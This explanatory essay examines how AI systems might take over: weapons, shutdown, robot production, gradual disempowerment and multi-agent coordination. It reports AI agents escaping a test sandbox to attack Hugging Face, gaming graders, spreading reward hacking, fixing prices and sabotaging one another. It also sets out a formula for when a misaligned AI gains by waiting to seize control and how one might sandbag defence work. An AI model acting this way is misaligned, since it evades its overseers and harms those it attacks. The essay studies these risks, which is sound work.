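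Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Unlike bombs and diseases, they could guard a building, enforce a curfew or protect a data centre. Every ruler so far has depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order or change sides, and many regimes have fallen when they did. An AI system would not face this risk if its weapons obeyed only it.

An old formula, Lanchester's square law, gives a rough idea of what such a force would need. It assumes that everyone on both sides can see and shoot at everyone else, and it measures the fighting strength of a force as

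e × n²

where n is the number of fighters and e is how effective each one is. Because the number is squared, a force with a third as many fighters as its opponent has to make each of them nine times as effective to be its equal. Real battles are messier, since terrain, surprise and supplies matter a great deal. But the formula suggests that cheap machines in large numbers would be more useful to an AI system than a few excellent ones, and whoever controls the factories decides how many there are.

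Holding territory takes more machines than it first appears to. If a drone can fly for time t and then needs time c to recharge, keeping one in the air over each of P places takes

P × (t + c) ÷ t

drones. With half an hour of flight and an hour of charging, each place needs three. Continuous watch over 100,000 places would take 300,000 drones, as well as electricity, spare parts and somebody to repair them. That number of drones is no longer unrealistic. By 2025 both armies in Ukraine were using drones by the million, but they still relied on infantry to take and hold ground. Human operators also controlled most of the drones.

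Machines can already match skilled pilots at some kinds of flying. In 2023 a team at the University of Zurich reported in *Nature* that its autonomous drone, Swift, had won 15 of 25 races against three champion drone pilots. Swift knew the course in advance, and nobody tried to jam its signals or shoot it down. The races show that a small computer can control a fast aircraft better than an expert can, but not that an AI system could command an army.

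There is much better evidence that autonomous weapons can exist than that a pathogen capable of killing everyone can. But no one has conquered or governed a country with machines alone, and an army of machines large enough to try would be hard to hide while people were paying for it. The more likely danger is that governments build such forces themselves, for use against one another, and put AI in charge of more and more of their decisions. An AI system would then have to take command of an existing force, which could be easier than creating one and would leave people much less time to respond.

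### Weapons nobody has invented

Some writers, including Yudkowsky and Soares, expect a superintelligence to win with technology that people have not thought of. Vermeer says the usual candidate is nanotechnology, meaning machines built with molecular precision. K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He argued that such machines could copy themselves, and that living cells prove this is physically possible.

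The history of nuclear weapons gives the general claim some support. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938, and less than seven years later the United States destroyed two cities with atomic bombs. A study like RAND's, done in 1930, would have missed atomic bombs, so a list of known weapons can't show that people are safe from unknown ones.

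But the same history is also a reason for doubt. Governments have spent enormous sums on weapons research since 1945, and nothing they have found has changed the balance of power as suddenly as the atomic bomb did. Perhaps few such discoveries remain, or perhaps they need a better mind than ours, and we can't tell which from past failures. The example of living cells has limits too. Bacteria have had billions of years to improve at copying themselves, and they still have to find food, survive heat and cold, and compete with other organisms. A designed machine might do better at some of this, but it would also need energy and raw materials.

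AI's recent successes in mathematics make it more plausible that AI systems will discover things people have missed. They don't show that any particular weapon is possible, because a weapon, unlike a proof, has to work in the physical world. There may also be undiscovered defences, such as a treatment that works against many viruses, and people could use their own AI systems to look for them.

An argument that a superintelligence would think of something can't be refuted by experiment, so the weight it deserves depends mostly on how far above human ability we assume the system is. It deserves little weight for a system only moderately better than the best scientists, because that system would have to test an unfamiliar weapon and build it in quantity, and both take time and leave traces. The atomic bomb needed whole new towns and factories, and Soviet spies learned of it years before its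 first test. A weapon that could be developed and made in one small laboratory would give much less warning. Biological weapons come closest to this among the kinds people already understand.

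## Switching AI off, and AI's dependence on people

The most common objection to an AI takeover is that people could unplug the machines. AI systems run on chips that people own, in buildings with fences, guards and circuit breakers. Epoch AI estimates in "Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026" (September 2026) that the computers in the largest operating data centre, Colossus 2, can draw 946 megawatts, roughly what 750,000 American homes use. Nobody could hide a site that large. It also needs cooling, technicians to replace failed parts and, every few years, new chips from a supply chain that runs through many countries. People do this work and could stop. An AI system that depends on people for its electricity therefore seems to have no hope of defeating them, however intelligent it is.

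Governments can also act quickly against a model if its owner obeys. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reports in "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026). *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) notes that the controls on one model, Claude Fable 5, came only days after its release. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Neither the company nor the models resisted, so we can learn little from this case about switching off a system that resists.

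The argument from visible data centres applies better to training a model than to running it. At the speed NVIDIA measured, one rack of 72 GB300 chips can run about 4,000 agents, and it uses about as much electricity as a hundred homes. Closing the biggest sites would greatly reduce the number of copies but wouldn't stop them all. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) similarly says that powerful systems run across many computers and there is "no single plug to pull".

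*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that authorities would have to know where the chips are before they could stop all AI activity. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on AI governance therefore treats an "off switch" as something people still have to build, out of technology, laws and institutions. One proposal, from the think tank CNAS, is a chip that runs only with a valid licence. Unlike ordinary chips, these would stop unless people acted to keep them running. According to Axios, versions of the technology exist but would need much better protection against tampering, and all the countries with access to such chips would have to cooperate.

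### Why people might leave it on

Karnofsky accepts in his Cold Takes essay that people could attack or shut down the few areas that hold most of the servers if everyone could see AI systems trying to defeat humanity, but he argues that they might not see it in time. Systems seeking power could behave well until they were strong, which 80,000 Hours calls "strategic patience". By the time anyone wanted to switch them off, they might have human allies who had been deceived, threatened or promised a reward. These allies could provide property and labour, and the authorities would have to face them as well as the machines.

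Profit is another obstacle to switching AI off. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine shutting down Google's web services, which run on millions of servers in dozens of places. Google has already paid for the software, so keeping it online is cheap and very profitable, and the company probably wouldn't shut down even if it could. This explains why a company might ignore a vague suspicion about its AI. The argument is less convincing for an open attack, because governments have stopped profitable industries when the danger was obvious. On 11 September 2001, for example, American air traffic controllers cleared the country's skies of civilian aircraft within a few hours.

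The controllers knew where every plane was and could tell each pilot to land. Officials dealing with a dangerous AI system might have no comparable information or control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and analysts played the president's security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, power and water systems killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computers worldwide.

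In all four exercises, participants doubted that the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of the affected systems. They had no list of what to unplug first, and they would have needed help from the companies, some of them foreign, that built the machines. They also worried about the social and economic harm a shutdown would cause. RAND's scenario assumed that the agents were already widespread, so the exercises are evidence about how prepared the government is but not about how likely such an event is.

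The cost of a shutdown also affects how sure people need to be before they order one. If C is the cost of switching AI off, H is the harm of a takeover, and p is the probability that a takeover is under way and that a shutdown would stop it, then switching off is worthwhile when

p > C ÷ H

If switching AI off would do a thousandth as much harm as a takeover, leaders would be justified in doing it once they thought there was a 0.1 per cent chance of a takeover. If hospitals, food deliveries and payments all rely on AI, and switching it off would do a fifth as much harm as a takeover, they would need to think the chance was 20 per cent. An AI system that waited before trying to take control would benefit from this growing dependence without doing anything, since companies would create the dependence themselves.

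### What AI would need to run without people

If AI systems won a conflict and the people who maintained them were dead or refused to work, the most urgent problem would be electricity. Most grids would probably fail within days without people or machines to constantly balance supply and demand, bring in fuel and repair lines after storms. A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could last much longer, but something would still have to repair the pumps, cables and cooling equipment.

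New chips would be less urgent. If a share f of the existing chips fails each year, the share that still works after t years is

(1 − f)^t

If a tenth of the working chips failed every year, 59 per cent would still work after five years and 35 per cent after ten. The AI system would eventually have to make replacements, which is one of the hardest manufacturing jobs in the world. Most of the best AI chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. These rely on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, the most advanced of which have about 100,000 parts. An AI system that had captured a chip factory would still need the companies that supply its gases, mirrors and spare parts, as well as those companies' own suppliers.

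Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, estimates that an economy without human workers could double in size about once a year if it put all its output into building more machines and factories. Today's economy can't grow this fast because there would be nobody to staff the new factories. Binder bases his estimate on US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He assumes that AI can do any work people can do, including controlling machinery, and that production methods stay as they were in 2017.

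That speed applies to an economy that is already automated. Binder expects that, starting from today's factories, electricity generation will double in about four years and robot production will reach tens of millions in a few years. During that time, factories might employ more people.

He also argues that a few jobs machines can't do would hardly matter. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that one, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short. This is a good argument about growth, but it doesn't apply to an AI system trying to manage without people, because a power station that needs a person for one task in 20 stops when that person leaves.

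### Robots in late 2026

People or machines have to do the physical work, and general-purpose robots are improving quickly. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that a type of robot that cost about $1 million in the mid-2000s now costs around $50,000. OpenAI's Astra wasn't designed to control machines, but it can teach itself to paint a picture with a robotic arm. The head of one robotics laboratory expects that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

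Counts of humanoid robot shipments vary widely. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*. *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (Yu, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure. A Chinese industry group counted more than 40,000 from China alone but did not disclose how it counted, according to *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026). The sources agree that Chinese companies made nearly all of the robots.

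The number of these robots doing economically productive work is still fairly small, according to An ninh Thủ đô. The research firm Counterpoint found that more than 60 per cent of shipments in that half-year were for entertainment, data collection or research. Smart Analytics Global puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 per cent. The two categories may overlap, because some commercial customers hire robots to perform.

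The best-known factory trial took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over 11 months a Figure 02 robot loaded 90,000 metal parts for welding, or about one every 50 seconds while it was running. It ran for about 1,250 hours, roughly 16 per cent of the time, though this may reflect the factory's schedule more than the robot's abilities. It did the same job throughout, in an area prepared for it. Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi* adds that such robots slow down or stop when a part or its position changes.

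At a Chinese factory that makes wheel bearings, robots load parts correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. Each part takes them 35 to 40 seconds, compared with about 15 for a skilled person, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. At a 98 per cent success rate, a robot that handles 90 parts an hour would fail almost twice an hour, and somebody has to deal with those failures. The robots needed about 15,000 practice attempts to learn to grip the parts, and City News Service doesn't expect humanoids to do more skilled work on cars, such as wiring and welding, for at least eight years.

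The manufacturer AGIBOT (2026) reports better results from another factory, with a success rate above 99 per cent and some cycles as short as 13 seconds. These figures are the company's own, but they suggest that speed may not be a problem for long in simple, repeated jobs. Maintaining a data centre or a power station is different, because much of the work is finding out what has gone wrong.

Companies still describe most of their larger projects as plans. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 humanoids over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026)). Vedomosti's *Андроиды выходят на смену* (2026) reports that Samsung wants its factories fully or almost fully automated by 2030, but concludes that humanoids still need people.

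### How fast robot production could grow

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) describes a scenario in which robots suddenly become good enough to do most manual work at the end of 2027, making demand for them almost unlimited. The last column gives the paper's estimates of how many robots a year factories could be making three years later.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Yearly rate at the end of 2030 |
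|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million achievable, 8–15 million most likely |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | — |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | — |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

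The six-month doubling time for humanoids is unlikely to last, because the growth started from a tiny number and most buyers so far have wanted the robots for research or marketing. Smart Analytics Global forecasts 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies doubling about every 16 months.

Most parts of a humanoid robot are easy to get, except the reducer, a set of gears that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of one important type each year, and a typical humanoid needs six, so even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only about 500,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière think reducer production could grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand. New factories would also take six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Making 10 million humanoids a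 year would take about as much floor space as 20 of Tesla's Texas factories, and 40,000 to 120,000 factory workers.

Even this would not replace the human workforce quickly. Ten million robots that worked around the clock and did as much per hour as a person would do the work of about 44 million full-time employees, while several hundred million people work in manufacturing alone. An AI system would need only enough of the economy to supply itself. Nobody knows how small that part could be, and nobody has built even a small industry that runs and repairs itself without people.

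These estimates assume that human managers are in charge and leave out robots that build other robots, which could make later growth much faster. A superintelligence might also design simpler factories. But the first factories would have to be built with existing equipment, and people would see the construction.

### Attacking too early

An AI system that destroyed human society in 2026 would probably destroy itself, because the machines that could keep its power and cooling running barely exist. RAND's study of extinction listed the ability to operate without people as one of its four requirements. This is a strong reason to doubt that AI could currently cause human extinction and survive it, but a system that ruled people could still order or pay them to keep working.

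Dependence on people therefore gives a capable system a reason to wait, but waiting has risks of its own. Its developers might discover its aims, retrain it or replace it with a newer model. If an attempt now would succeed with probability p₀, a later attempt would succeed with probability p₁, and q is the chance that people remove the system in the meantime, then waiting gives it a better chance when

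p₁ × (1 − q) > p₀

Suppose an AI system has a 5 per cent chance of taking control if it tries now and a 60 per cent chance if it tries later. Even with an 80 per cent chance of being removed before then, it should wait, because its overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.2, or 12 per cent. If the chance of removal is 95 per cent, waiting gives it only a 3 per cent chance, so it does better to act now. Frequent replacement could therefore provoke early attempts that are likely to fail. These would be dangerous, but they would also show people that the threat was real. A system that cared about its successor's aims, or expected to be treated well if it cooperated, might choose differently.

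### Warning signs

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover, but doubts that people could always act on them in time. He compares AI systems to a population planning a revolution, which mostly waits to attack until it sees a chance to win. Revolutions can move fast. In Romania, protests began in Timișoara on 16 December 1989, and by 22 December the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu had fled the capital. People who had hidden their opinions for years spoke up once they saw others doing so.

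Unlike a dictator's secret police, AI developers can run the same model thousands of times in invented situations, record everything it does and retrain it. But a model that recognises these tests may behave well in them, and a sudden change in its behaviour could still surprise its developers.

The incidents of 2026 offer some evidence that people do notice and respond, but slowly. OpenAI's agents were active for four days when they broke into Hugging Face, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). Anthropic found three break-ins since April in its own tests, but only after OpenAI's incident prompted it to look. AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing.

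When an AI monitor reports that an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, OpenAI staff must now pause the agent unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI told Axios that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That would be a large improvement, though it is easier to detect an incident that has already been studied than a new one.

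Politicians have responded more slowly. Members of Congress introduced two bills. The AI Kill Switch Act would require leading companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models in an emergency, and the other bill would require them to report serious incidents within seven days. Neither had become law when the article on Lieu's site appeared in August.

Karnofsky predicted that scattered incidents would not lead the world to stop using AI, and so far he has been right. 80,000 Hours adds that people may become complacent if a series of minor failures does no great harm. But these incidents also led to better monitoring, which a patient system would have to overcome.

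Even a clear sign of danger is of limited use if people misread it. The officials in RAND's exercises wanted to mobilise against China if it was behind the attack and to work closely with China if a rogue AI system was, but they could not easily do both. An attack by an AI system that looked like another country's work could therefore lead governments to fight each other when they most needed to cooperate.

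### Losing control without an attack

People could also lose control without a conflict. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that AI systems could permanently disempower humanity just by becoming better than people at most jobs and decisions. No system would have to plan a takeover, and no single improvement in AI would have to be large.

Their argument starts from why governments and economies serve people. Voting and consumer choice are part of the reason, but they think a less visible part is that these institutions can't work without human labour. Companies need employees, who spend their wages on what they want. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and have to keep them reasonably content. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century. If AI does the work more cheaply, that share could fall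 towards zero, and the institutions would lose much of their reason to serve people.

Competition drives the process, because a company that insists on human approval for every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide, and a cautious government may fear falling behind its rivals. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend those profits on lobbying and advertising, which makes it harder for voters to slow them down.

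Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In "relative" disempowerment, people stay wealthy but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose AI systems direct 1 per cent of all output, and that amount doubles every year while the output people direct grows by 3 per cent a year. After ten years people would have a third more than before, but under 12 per cent of the total. In "absolute" disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. This could lead to human extinction even if no AI system intended it.

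Binder compares a fully automated country to a state funded by oil, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't need their taxes. Many oil states fit this description. Norway is an exception, perhaps because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil, which suggests that strong institutions can survive even when citizens lose economic leverage. But Norway's government still needed Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers.

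*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. This isn't certain, because institutions that had stopped working properly might also fail to build chip factories or keep the grid running. An early breakdown could give people a chance to reverse their loss of power. The argument applies less well to relative disempowerment, in which the economy works very well and most people feel better off.

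Better security and defences against new weapons would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because it involves no attempt at takeover. Making each AI system obey its owner would not prevent it either, if the owners were all competing to hand over decisions. People might still be able to switch the machines off, but doing so would mean losing systems they depended on for food, income and government.

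The two dangers can also combine. An AI system that attacked today would lack robots, automated factories and a secure supply of electricity. Over the next few decades, people may build all of these and put AI in charge of them for ordinary commercial reasons. A misaligned system would then need to do much less to take control.

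## Whether AI systems would act together and whether other AI would defend people

A large number of AI copies could defeat humanity only if enough of them worked towards the same end. Rival companies and governments will also have their own AI systems, and they won't want anyone else's system to seize power. This suggests a balance of power, in which any AI system that attacked would face others of similar ability.

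Karnofsky, in his essay on Cold Takes, calls this a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new military technology. But the objection assumes that each AI system sides with its owner. He argues that if AI systems collectively have aims that differ from people's and are willing to coordinate, it doesn't help that many companies own them. The outcome then depends on the total number and resources of AI systems compared with those of people.

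The reply is correct but limited, because Karnofsky asks readers to assume coordination from the start. Two AI systems whose goals differ from people's may also have goals that differ from each other's. But an attacker may not need every other system to join it. A defending system would help the attacker greatly just by working slowly or not reporting what it detected.

### Why copies might cooperate and why they might not

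Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably have the same aims. They can also exchange messages in seconds and predict one another well. If their aim is for the world to be a certain way, they all seek the same result. But if each copy aims for a high score on its own task, they may compete, like two people who both want the same job.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that show both cooperation and conflict. In one, three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still used a public list to match one another's prices to the penny.

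In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to convert the same program, each into a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran this 120 times with each model. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one copy locking the others out, or did not end at all, whereas 98 per cent of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. So different instructions can set copies of one model against each other, but some newer models are good at making peace. In many of the truces the copies also asked a person to settle the matter, which they would be unlikely to do if they were conspiring against people.

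AI agents can act alike without acting together. When 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the project. In a game that rewarded cooperation, all the agents betrayed one another at the same time and all ended up worse off. In a third test, agents sharing a queue sent it 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117.

Groups of agents also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision among four agents, so that the facts they all shared supported the wrong choice and the facts known to only one agent supported the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time. Groups of the other models did so 17 to 36 per cent of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A takeover involving many copies would depend on their ability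 to combine what they know, because a copy that noticed a fatal flaw in the plan would have to convince the rest.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up bad behaviour from one another without agreeing on anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 agents, mostly running on six leading models. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. It could submit honest code, report the fault, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

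When working alone, 7 per cent of agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams whose members could see one another's work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw them still went on to cheat.

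Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in every network. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. The share of all agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent in three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

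The cheating probably spread because agents that saw a cheat accepted seemed to take it as permission, and because it showed them a method that worked. Vaid found some support for both explanations. Neither requires the agents to share a purpose, since each was only trying to get its own code accepted. The habit did not always last. In one experiment, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent, and in the large networks no agent cheated on the second problem.

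Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. This gives some hope that some AI systems will hold out when others misbehave. However, Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so people can't rely on one developer's models in every situation.

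Some agents go further and oppose those that cheat. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on 71 mathematical problems and had been told not to cheat. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs, and no problems were left 27 minutes later, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. But about a quarter of the agents resisted by auditing suspicious proofs, boycotting the cheaters or filing complaints. Although all the agents had the same training, they did not take the same side. The complaints did little good at the time because nobody was actively monitoring the channel they went to (Import AI, 2026).

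### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack, and that the company had detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. Hugging Face did not yet know whose system it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI linked the attack to its models on 20 July and announced this the next day.

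OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of what followed. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Many had tasks that were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another were among them. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for others on an internal system, and then a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private collections of code.

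*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the best account of how the agents cooperated. The three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI and examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. The agents invented rules for sharing equipment, though these sometimes broke down in disputes.

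Some agents also gave up their own chance of success to get information for the rest, often under pressure from others. An agent that cared only about its own score would have little reason to do this unless it thought it had already failed, as several of them did. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest time, 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group, while 97 wanted to learn about the program that would grade them and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. An AI system made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them closely.

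The two accounts differ on which motive mattered most. OpenAI's report says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already work out the answers and were mainly looking for ways to get them past the grader. The agents believed the grader would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. OpenAI did not use such a grader, so hundreds of agents spent days trying to defeat a check that didn't exist. They divided up the work well, but none of them corrected the mistaken belief that much of it was based on.

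OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the habit of collaborating spread from there to improvised channels, and that training then rewarded this. If so, the cooperation came partly from how OpenAI trained the model, and developers could train models differently. They may be reluctant to, because agents that work well in teams are more useful. The test also ran without many of the protections OpenAI applies to its products. In a later experiment, the standard instructions and software around the model made attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

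Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues found one that refused to take part, and none that tried to alert a person. Unlike the agents in DeepMind's study, these agents had no obvious way to complain. Most had found the message board because they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that joined were not a fair sample of the model's usual behaviour.

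### Working together without a plan against people

The agents in these cases were trying to pass tests. Investigators found no plan to gain lasting power over people. The attack on Hugging Face had largely died down by the time the company locked out the last agents, because most of them had stopped running. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the group kept to its unambitious goal throughout. A plan against humanity would need aims that outlast a single task, and a reason for copies with different tasks to keep sharing those aims for months or years.

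Anderson nevertheless expects groups of agents to become more ambitious, because an agent can often achieve a modest aim alone but has more reason to recruit others for a large one. He admits that the evidence from Hugging Face is mixed. His warning that many copies could go wrong at once without planning to seems stronger. If they all work on the same company's code, something in it that misleads one of them may mislead them all. People would then face thousands of misbehaving agents on the same day and would have had no conspiracy to detect beforehand.

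Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, draws a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She writes that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that a later group of agents could keep a hidden presence inside an AI company, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. But she also says that these agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky or to plan for the long term. They lacked a lasting common aim, and the incident gives little indication of how easily one would arise, so it is difficult to say how far towards takeover they had come. The incident does show that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without being asked, which many people would have doubted a year earlier.

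### "AI 2027" and Buterin's reply

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in 2025. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds misaligned superintelligent systems, which win the trust of the company and the government. These systems make a deal with their Chinese counterparts, and the AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

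Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote a reply that accepts most of this story for the sake of argument but argues that an AI victory is far from certain. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, quotes and answers it. Buterin thinks *AI 2027* has the technology of attack improve enormously while defences stay much as they are. He argues that if the world's strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters against disease. People might wear devices that protect them from infection, and AI systems running on their own computers could help them resist manipulation. Software would also become harder to break into. Buterin does not expect people to win easily, and he says that a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous.

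Kokotajlo expects real events would be messier than the scenario, and agrees that a friendly rival AI could foil any particular method of attack if it prepared in time. His main objection is that there might be no friendly rival. If the only superintelligent systems are misaligned, they would be the ones building the filters and protective devices. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, adds in the same discussion that these systems could fail to produce whichever defence stood in their way, or produce a poor version of it.

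Yudkowsky doubts that defences would come first, even without sabotage. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with chatbots, and he asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of these delusions. This is a fair question about how companies set priorities, though a threat to everyone's life would presumably get more attention.

The participants also disagree about whether several misaligned systems would cooperate. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher, thinks they could overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. A commenter replies that one of three such systems might do better by betraying the others if people offered it 80 per cent of the world's future resources instead of a third. Finnveden doubts that humanity would credibly make such an offer. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, argues that people could not enforce the bargain, because the system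 could break it as soon as it no longer needed them. But the systems would have a similar problem enforcing a bargain with one another, at least if one were likely to become much stronger than the rest.

### How far ahead the leading system is

Buterin's argument depends on the second-strongest AI being close enough to the strongest to be useful. Kokotajlo thinks the defenders probably could not overcome a six-month lead. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, but he expects the extra work of making a system trustworthy to delay a careful company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, who also studies how fast AI might advance, considers a six-month lead acceptable because both the defences and the takeover would involve physical construction that takes years.

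Kokotajlo and Davidson are partly talking about different situations. A lead is worth more when AI is improving faster. At the pace AISI estimated for hacking in February 2026, a doubling every 4.7 months, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of 2.4 and a three-month lead a factor of 1.6. If AI systems had taken over AI research and some ability were doubling every month, the same leads would be worth factors of 64 and 8. Kokotajlo has this second situation in mind. Davidson's point about physical construction still applies in that situation, but the leader might use the time to find a kind of attack that the defenders had not thought of.

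So the danger is greater if progress speeds up suddenly, and if one company or a merged national project pulls away from the others. Davidson takes this as a reason to oppose putting all advanced AI development into a single project. Having more developers would also make it likelier that somebody's system was trustworthy. If each of k developers succeeds in building a trustworthy system with probability p, and their successes are independent, the chance that at least one does is

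1 − (1 − p)^k

If four developers each have an independent 30 per cent chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 76 per cent. But Demski notes that even hundreds of companies would be using similar methods and data. If any failure came from a cause they all shared, the chance of at least one failing would stay close to 30 per cent however many companies there were.

### Whether people can trust the defenders' AI

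A misaligned system assigned to develop defences would risk giving itself away by doing the job badly. Davidson suggests that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising ideas for defence and ask human experts for their own list. If the experts thought of something excellent that the AI had left out, this would be some evidence that it was holding back, and the company could retrain it. Kokotajlo replies that people would disagree about which ideas were excellent, so the AI could fund impressive projects and neglect those that would have stopped it. Finnveden thinks Davidson's method could work if the whole company took the danger seriously. Kokotajlo accepts this, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted their AI and ignored a few worried employees.

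People already depend on AI to check AI. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, to analyse it. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Greenblatt had no strong reason to expect sabotage this time, but thinks that will probably change, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

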